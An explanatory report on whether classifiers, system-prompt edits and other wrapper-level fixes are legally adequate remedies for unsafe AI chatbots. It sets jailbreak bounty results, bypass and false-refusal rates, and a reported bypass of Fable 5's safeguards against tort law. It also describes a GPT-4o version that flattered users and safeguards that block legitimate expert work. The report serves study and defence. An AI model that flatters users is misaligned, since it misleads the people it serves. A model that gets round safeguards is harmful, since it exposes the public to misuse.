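# Output filters, classifiers and system-prompt changes as legally adequate fixes for unsafe AI products

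## The parts of an AI product and the legal duties of its maker

The US Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) defines an AI chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation by generating replies to what a user types. The chatbot is built around a model, whose weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds to text. Other software around the model controls who may use it, what text reaches it and which of its answers reach the user. When a chatbot causes harm, its maker can change either part. Retraining means any further training that changes the weights, from a short fine-tune to a whole new model. A wrapper-level fix is a safety change to the surrounding software that leaves the weights unchanged, such as a filter, a new standing instruction or a lower usage limit.

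Whether a fix made around the model, such as an output filter, is enough depends on both engineering and law. The legal question has no single answer, because courts and regulators may be deciding on compensation for someone already hurt, on what the maker must do next, or on whether the product may stay on sale. A filter can settle one of these issues and leave the others open, partly because of where it sits in the product.

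### One request, from login to reply

Products differ in their arrangement and run some checks in parallel, but a typical request takes roughly the following route.

An AI product also includes controls tied to the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's software estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and how long the account has existed. A prediction of "under 18" switches on extra protections, which an adult can remove by sending a live selfie or a government ID to an outside verification firm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, also describes programmes that give only vetted users access to the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity functions. The maker can change these controls without changing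 the model's weights. It can tighten a threshold or close an account within hours, though building a new age check takes longer.

The next part is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one account may send in a given period. An engineer can change this setting in minutes. It mostly hinders people who send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request in search of one that works, and it does not affect the content of any single reply.

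The text then passes to an input classifier, a separate program that scores what the user sends and can block it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that engineers build a traditional classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labeling each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the classifier to distinguish them. The classifier never receives the policy, so changing the policy requires retraining. A newer kind of classifier is a language model that is given the policy with each message it classifies, and OpenAI can revise that policy in a live product faster than it could retrain a classifier. Engineers can also change the score at which a classifier blocks a message without any training. Retraining a classifier still counts as a wrapper-level change because it doesn't alter the weights of the model that answers the user.

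If a request is not blocked, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in its Claude apps, which supplies current information and encourages behaviour such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products, so a fix to the app's prompt can leave those products unchanged. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes, plus whatever testing the operator thinks it needs. But the prompt is only text, and how reliably the model follows it depends on the weights produced by training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a policy, placed in the system message, on when to ask the user before taking a risky action. OpenAI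 says one advantage of this approach is that it can update the policy quickly when problems appear.

Then the model writes the reply. Makers train models to refuse certain requests, which is itself a safeguard. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The maker has to retrain the model to change how the model itself tends to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers train the model on examples of ideal answers, have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model then goes through safety tests, expert trials and a small release to some users. An operator can also go back to an earlier version of the model, which replaces the weights without any training.

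One recent design makes it harder to separate the model from its wrapper. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained an adjustable refusal boundary into GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can adjust that boundary for a particular user without further training.

An output classifier scores what the model produces and can block it before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks both before and after image generation. A classifier can block the written request before it reaches the image generator, a monitor then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and the same monitor checks the finished image before it is displayed. In the larger GPT-5.6 models, some classifiers work on the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it writes.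 When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it or let it resume. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A maker that retrains a model may therefore have to rebuild some of the safeguards around it.

The maker may still act on a reply after it is sent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for signs of misuse, trained staff who review flagged accounts in context, and bans for serious violations. A ban takes effect at the first step, when the banned user next tries to log in.

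The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this stacking of safeguards defence-in-depth, which is meant to limit the damage when one of them fails. The benefit depends on the layers failing on different inputs, which is why OpenAI does GPT-5.6's safety training on biology separately from the training of its classifiers. Stacking also complicates the evidence, because a company may have separate test results for the bare model and the whole system. OpenAI, for example, runs its tests for disallowed content on the model without the surrounding safeguards. A lawyer who presents bare-model results as if they described the whole system will overstate the danger that customers faced.

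### Why makers change the wrapper first

Speed is the most obvious reason to change a system prompt rather than retrain a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. A corrected version would have needed new training and another round of testing, and OpenAI had released only five major updates in the preceding year.

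Cost also favors fixes outside the model, at least at first. Adding a line to a system prompt costs almost nothing. But a classifier uses computing power on every message it checks, and in some launches OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. Over a few years, a model that needs less monitoring might well be cheaper.

Changing a model's weights also carries a greater risk of breaking something than adding a filter. An operator who regrets a filter can switch it off and restore the product's earlier behaviour, but the effects of changing weights are harder to contain. The flattering version of GPT-4o combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery. Customers who have built a business on a model's current behaviour do not want unexpected changes like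 this. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has tied each model name to a single fixed snapshot, which a wrapper-level fix does not change.

A new filter changes the customer's experience, because what already worked keeps working only for requests the filter lets through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

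Developers sometimes use prompting as a temporary fix until they can train the model itself. OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting to keep them from overwriting users' changes to files. It then trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without relying on that prompting.

### The legal vocabulary

Most claims for injury by a chatbot fall under tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or to property. In the United States, tort law is largely state law. For example, the suits over health-related AI that the Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* surveys rest primarily on state statutes and state common law, which judges develop case by case.

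Negligence is the tort of carelessness. It is based on a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A manufacturer's duty covers design, manufacturing and warnings, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The claimant must show that the maker owed the duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. To prove causation, the claimant must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the complaint is about a missing filter, this means showing that the filter would have caught the specific reply that caused the injury.

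The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* defines product liability as the civil liability of a manufacturer or seller for injury that its product causes. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. According to the Service's tort primer, the claimant generally has to show only that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes a product legally unsafe even when the maker built it as intended. Many US courts require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that is safer and practicable, and an obvious candidate is the same chatbot with a filter. Failure to warn means that the maker did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

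How well these doctrines fit a chatbot is still in dispute. Claimants have brought both design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against AI companies, but the law firm McGuireWoods' newsletter *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) calls it an open question whether a model's output is a product at all. If it is a service, causation becomes harder to prove. The newsletter also suggests that, because makers update software continuously, courts could plausibly impose a continuing duty to warn and to add safety features as evidence of harm accumulates. The European Union's Product Liability Directive does treat software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, as the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes.

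A claimant who wins usually receives damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, usually with penalties for disobedience. In a recall, the maker takes back, repairs or replaces products that customers already have, voluntarily or because an agency requires it. For software, the repair may be an update. A regulatory prohibition is an agency's ban on selling or operating a product, permanently or until the maker meets a condition.

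### One filter, three legal questions

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller to take for back pain. The chatbot gives a daily dose three times the limit on the packet, and the user takes it and suffers liver damage. Nine days later, the maker adds an output classifier that blocks any reply stating a daily dose above the labelled limit. The model's weights have not changed, so it would still generate the same dangerous answer to the same question, but the classifier would block the answer before the user saw it.

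The injured user's claim for damages concerns the chatbot as it stood on the day of the conversation, so adding the filter later does not defeat the claim. In a US federal court, the user also cannot present the filter as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect, and state courts have equivalent rules, as the product liability lawyer Mark Boyko and a co-author describe. The treatise section *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* counts safety devices, changed warnings and design modifications among these measures. But if the maker argues that no such filter was feasible, the user may cite the later filter to show that one was. The user may also point to dosage filters that other companies were already running before the injury.

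If the user or a state attorney general also asks for an injunction, the judge must consider future harm. The filter then counts for a good deal, since a danger that has passed gives little reason for an order. But the maker switched the filter on in an afternoon and could switch it off just as quickly. Although engineers value that flexibility, it gives a judge reason to want the filter written into a binding order. The judge would also want to know whether the filter covers the API and whether it recognises a dose given in Spanish or one that the model spreads over two messages. If the gaps are serious, the order might require more than a filter.

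Meanwhile a regulator is considering whether the chatbot may stay on the market. If the governing rule concerns what reaches the public, the regulator can assess the model and filter together, and a filter that works may be enough. If the rule concerns the model itself, such as what data the maker was allowed to train it on, filtering the replies may not correct a violation. The regulator's decision is separate from the injured user's lawsuit, so the maker could lose permission to sell even after compensating the user in full, and could still owe damages if it keeps that permission.

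A month later the chatbot advises a second user to take four tablets every two hours. The filter checks for daily totals, finds none, and lets the reply through. The second user has a new claim for a past injury, this time about a chatbot that includes the filter. The maker can show that it took a precaution, but it can no longer say that it did not foresee the harm.

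## Input and output classifiers: how they work and how often they fail

The dosage filter in the painkiller example missed a dangerous reply because its maker had written a rule only about daily totals. The classifiers that large AI companies use are usually less brittle because they learn from examples instead of checking for one pattern, but they still depend on what someone thought to write down at the start.

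### From written rules to a score

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company builds its classifiers. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications, and the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifier tends to block too much harmless material.

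The researchers gave these rules to a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other software translated and reworded the examples for variety, and a model also generated attempts to get round the safeguards. The researchers added harmless messages from contractors, then trained language models to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. With this method, a company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting until real users are harmed. But the rules and the model that wrote the examples limit their variety, so they may omit a dosing schedule that nobody thought of.

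Anthropic's output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the finished reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the score passes a set threshold. This safeguard can fail even when the score is correct if the software acts on it too late. During testing, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which is more than enough to state a dose.

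Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold catches more dangerous replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a maker tests a dosage classifier, which scores replies from 0 to 1, on 1,000 dangerous replies and 100,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.9, it might miss 80 of the dangerous replies and block 20 of the harmless ones. At 0.5, it might miss only 15 but block 400. The bypass rate, the share of a stated set of attempts that get prohibited output past the safeguards, would fall from 8% to 1.5%. The false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block, would rise from 0.02% to 0.4%. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero. Chinese standards set a limit for each.

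Some makers deliberately accept many false refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin was much wider than at any earlier launch for Claude Fable 5, whose underlying model is unusually good at hacking. One benefit is that a person who gets slightly past the classifier may still reach only harmless material.

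Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so a maker that wants fewer of both has to improve the classifier. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the safeguard. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" trigger on dangerous material, but it gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

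### What happens after a flag

When a classifier flags a message, the simplest response is to refuse and let the user try again. Anthropic lets a Fable user edit the blocked message and resend it, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. This helps users whose innocent questions triggered the filter, but it also gives attackers another attempt. To hinder coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those that its biology classifier stops. A stricter product can close the conversation, which forces attackers to start over but does the same to honest users halfway through a long piece of work.

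A third response, which Fable 5 made prominent in June 2026, is to pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that trigger the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The product tells the user when this happens. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Whether safeguards can make a product legally acceptable is therefore a practical question here, because Anthropic would not have sold the model to the public without them.

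Routing a flagged request to a weaker model disrupts customers less than refusing it, so the maker can use a more sensitive classifier. But Anthropic says that companies using Fable 5 through the API should set up the switch themselves, so the same flag can produce an answer in one product and an error in another. A weaker model is also safer only when the danger comes from the model's ability. Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Fable 5, but a weaker model has no obvious advantage when the danger is a wrong dose of painkiller, and it might well make that mistake more often.

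A flag can also send a conversation to a human reviewer, usually after the user has read the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding and assigns it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the 78% is measured against another classifier, it would overstate the share of harmful conversations the system catches if both missed the same ones. Human review can lead to a ban or a better filter, but it comes too late for a user who has already acted on the reply.

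### The 2025 and 2026 systems

Anthropic built the first Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because someone trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

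The prototype was impractical to sell because, as Anthropic acknowledged, it refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. The researchers then built a lighter version and tested it against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On real traffic it refused an extra 0.38% of requests, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the 0.38% figure is for the lighter version, which the researchers had tested only with automated attacks. A lawyer could easily combine these results and wrongly attribute them to a single filter.

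*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of the 2025 design and three successors. The 2025 design scored requests and replies separately, but some replies look harmless without the request. The researchers replaced it with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of a reply together with the request. This cost about 50% more to run.

To save money, the system runs two classifiers in sequence. The first uses less computing power and screens every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to the second. Because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the activations the model already produces as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the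 final score for those exchanges combined the results of both stages. The whole system needs about 3.5% of the computing power that the 2025 design needed.

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version, now with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got useful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as useful if another AI model, grading with a checklist, gave it at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. The table gives their counts, with an exact 95% interval for each rate.

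| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per thousand queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 (0.0011–0.0320) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) | 0.050% |

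Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the intermediate two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a reward programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part as well as on the filter.

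### Whether the counts prove an improvement

A maker defending its newest filter in court might compare the first and last rows of that table, which show a 73% fall in the rate of serious vulnerabilities. An expert witness for the other side would ask how much of the drop could be due to chance, since the newer figure is based on a single event.

Statisticians often model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count from the average count. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval is the average at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which a count no higher than the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. For 13 events in 695 thousand queries, the limits are 6.92 and 22.23 events, or 0.0100 to 0.0320 per thousand queries. For one event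 in 198 thousand queries, they are 0.025 and 5.57 events, or 0.0001 to 0.0281 per thousand.

The two intervals overlap heavily. Intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so a careful expert would also compare the counts directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together and sent 22.2% of the queries to the production system. If both systems were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The probability of at most one doing so is

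0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

So two equally weak systems would produce a result this favorable to the new one about 15% of the time. The same method gives a 95% interval of less than 1% to about 180% for the ratio of the two rates. The test was too small for these counts alone to show whether the production system is harder to break. If testers had sent it 695,000 queries as well and found three vulnerabilities, a result that good would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

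The maker's expert could respond by pooling the three newer designs, which gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the maker's favour about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence, but someone who chooses a grouping after seeing the results can often find one that looks good.

The calculations also assume independent attempts under constant conditions. A tester who finds a weakness will send many variations of it, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for partial successes, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice material. The model behind the filter went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first row to Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Some of these changes probably helped attackers and others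 may have discouraged them, and the counts don't separate those effects from the filter's.

### Counting the people a filter turns away

In a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic without acting on its scores, the production system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 5,000 per ten million. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% refusal rate from the 2025 study, or 38,000 per ten million. However, their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, or 7,300 per ten million. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rate of either of the two intermediate designs.

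A refusal rate also differs from a false-refusal rate because it includes requests that the filter was right to block. Suppose that 100 of the ten million requests really sought help with a weapon and the classifier caught 95 of them. The other 4,905 blocked requests would be legitimate. They would make up 98% of all blocked requests, even though the false-refusal rate would be only 0.049%. This happens with any filter for a rare danger. Banning everyone whose message triggered this classifier would therefore be hard to defend, though sending them to a weaker model might be defensible.

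Most people will never trigger a weapons filter, but a chemist may trigger one every day. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports an extreme case in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the results, which moved it from second place to 94th. A court weighing a filter's benefits against its drawbacks would want figures for the affected profession, because an average over all traffic hides the effect on that group.

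### The measure a court would need

Failure rates for similar filters can differ by a factor of thousands, depending on what the researchers counted. Cunningham and colleagues measured a linear probe's bypass rate per attempt on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, and roughly 1.4% got through. That is 14 per thousand, nearly 3,000 times the production system's vulnerability rate of 0.005 per thousand. The gap is almost no evidence of which is safer, because the 1.4% includes individual harmful answers, while the vulnerability rate includes only methods that worked on at least six questions out of eight. It would therefore be wrong to tell a jury that the production system fails once in 198,000 attempts.

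The time taken to find a first universal jailbreak is a measure of an attacker's effort. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design, and 100 hours to find one for the exchange classifier. The testers reported these times themselves, and the averages exclude anyone who gave up.

In the case of the user who took the wrong dose of painkiller, a court would need the bypass rate per attempt, measured on ordinary questions like that user's. If comparable filters catch 90% of unsafe replies to such questions in testing, that is good evidence that a filter would have caught this reply, provided the reply was typical. Tests with skilled attackers would be of little use, because the user was not trying to get past any safeguard.

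A judge considering an injunction would need to know both the filter's miss rate and the volume of traffic. If a model writes 10,000 dangerous doses a month, a filter that misses 1% of them lets through 100. When a maker reports no misses, the size of the test matters, because a filter that catches all 300 dangerous replies in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

The number of hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak matters when the danger is a determined attacker, for instance if the victim of a cyberattack sues the maker of the model that the attacker used. A regulator would also want this figure when deciding whether a model with dangerous capabilities may stay on sale. The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is mainly useful to engineers comparing versions of a filter under the same test conditions. A court could do little with it because it depends so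 much on who the testers were and what the maker paid them.

### Results from outside testers and the newest models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system they tested. Protection also varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to a summary by the trade association techUK. Determined attackers have beaten many published defences, and in February 2026 AISI reported universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

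In mid-2026, companies' models still differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so its comparison avoids the changes in rewards and questions that complicate Anthropic's counts. A claimant could use the comparison to argue that better protection was available when a weaker product went on sale.

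Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a reward programme in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

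Within three days, on 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about several software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false refusals in routine coding as a result. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The news site CyberScoop described an agreement with the department to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers.

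A wrapper-level fix was enough to get the product back on the market in under three weeks. But the 99% figure covers one technique, which Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch. The bypass rate for unreported techniques would be more useful to a regulator, though no test can measure it directly.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to grade a bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels, from informational to critical. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools offer stays at the lowest level. The scale is a sensible way to decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first but a poor guide to liability, because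 a victim's loss is no smaller when the attacker could have used a different model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, one level below critical on the scale. The new classifiers cause fewer false refusals than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

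### Harms that a classifier can recognise

Classifiers work best when a reviewer could recognise the harm from the text or picture alone, as with a dose above the labelled limit or instructions for making a nerve agent. The sexualised edits of real people's photographs that xAI tried to stop with image filters on Grok are mostly recognisable too, although a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented. For content like this, a maker can write a clear rule, generate thousands of examples and measure the result.

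Classifiers do less well when the same words can be lawful or harmful depending on who is asking. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may send identical requests. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and neither appears reliably in the text. It chose to block most of this work for all Fable 5 users until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

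Classifiers are least suited to catching harm that builds up slowly over a long and outwardly ordinary conversation. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a lonely user for three months while he comes to believe that his relatives are plotting against him. Each reply, on its own, might pass as sympathy. An exchange classifier could in principle score the whole history, but someone would first have to label the training examples and decide at which of several hundred messages the sympathy became dangerous. A low threshold would cut off many people who are merely sad, while a high one might not flag anything until the third month. Blocking that reply would not undo the effect of the earlier ones.

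The published tests give little reason to think that classifiers would catch such cases. Cunningham and colleagues tested for weapons information, and when they compared classifiers on stored attacks, they cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words. Checks that cover a longer period are better suited to slow harm. Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But those checks are meant to find users who misuse the model, and the lonely user isn't misusing it. If he sued, he would struggle to identify a single reply that a classifier should have blocked, so his lawyers would more likely argue that the maker should have trained the model to behave differently.

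## Changing the system prompt

The maker of the lonely user's chatbot can quickly add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to confirm a user's suspicions about his family. This needs no labelled examples, and the model receives the instruction with every message, including the hundreds that a classifier would have let through. But unlike a classifier, which can block a reply after the model has written it, the instruction works only if the model follows it.

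### Why the model may not obey

A language model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one text, with markers showing who wrote each part, and calculates each new word from all of it. The prompt becomes a smaller part of that text as the conversation grows. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), if a model spread its attention (the weight it gives to earlier text) evenly, the prompt's share would fall in inverse proportion to the text's length. A 500-word prompt would get half the attention after 500 words of conversation and 1% after 49,500. Real models do not spread attention evenly, and attention is an unreliable guide to how much influence the prompt still has.

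The prompt gets its priority from training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI teaches its models as a process of elimination. The model should start with every possible reply and keep those that satisfy the system message, which OpenAI writes. It should then narrow these by applying the developer message, from the business building on the model, then the user's message, then text from tools such as a search engine. It should ignore any instruction that would leave no replies. For example, if the system message forbids recommending doses above the limit on the packet, the model should give a one-line answer to a user who wants one, but should not recommend a higher dose to a user who demands it.

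No separate program carries out this elimination, so the model has to learn to approximate it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by having another model write messages designed to make it break a higher-ranked rule. A short program checked whether each reply kept the rule, and the training made replies that did so more likely. Refusing a harmless request that looked forbidden counted as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the retrained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, down from 6.6%. Paid attackers who could keep revising their messages succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The same prompt can therefore work well on one model and badly on another, including the next version of the same product.

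### How often models follow the prompt

A system-prompt change works best against a plain request for something the prompt forbids. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, used a language model to write 300 policies for business chatbots. A school, for example, might use such a policy to stop its assistant from editing students' essays. They tested six models on 1,100 rules from these policies. The table shows how often the models clearly broke a rule.

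| Model | One request, no policy in prompt | One request, policy in prompt | Forbidden request after a few innocent ones | Adversarial conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

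For the last column, an AI attacker tried up to five strategies against each rule, and Varshney and colleagues counted the rule as broken if any of them worked, so the figures are not rates per conversation. The first two columns matter more for the user who took too much painkiller after asking one direct question. They would help him argue that one extra sentence in the system prompt would probably have prevented the injury, provided the model knew the limit on the packet.

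Newer models vary widely in how often they follow the system prompt when a user directly contradicts it. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 499 such conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations. On average the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1% and one version of Qwen 3 at 60.4%. In a subset of direct conflicts, average compliance rose from 78.3% when the prompt simply stated the rule to 93.2% when it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. A maker that left out such a clause would struggle to argue that a more reliable prompt was impractical.

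Makers often add a new rule to a prompt that already has dozens. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as required words and paragraph counts, with 20 trials of each combination of conditions. By 80 rules, no model produced any reply that obeyed all of them. The models may still have obeyed each rule most of the time, since a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 only 1.7% of the time. A court would need the failure rate for the safety rule, measured with the full prompt that customers receive.

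The evidence on whether models keep following a rule in long conversations is mixed. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), a user set one rule at the start. The seven models tested did the task and kept the rule 90.9% of the time at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. But *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that compliance declines steadily over 50 turns, even with a single rule.

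The user's requests may matter as much as the length of the conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with strict limits and a system prompt telling them to keep to the brief. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed for changes such as making the proposal more novel. Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure, although the models could still recite the limits almost perfectly. The lonely user may unintentionally apply similar pressure each time he asks the chatbot to agree with him a little more.

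### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI edited the system prompt of a new version of GPT-4o to reduce flattery that came mainly from training. OpenAI had trained this version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

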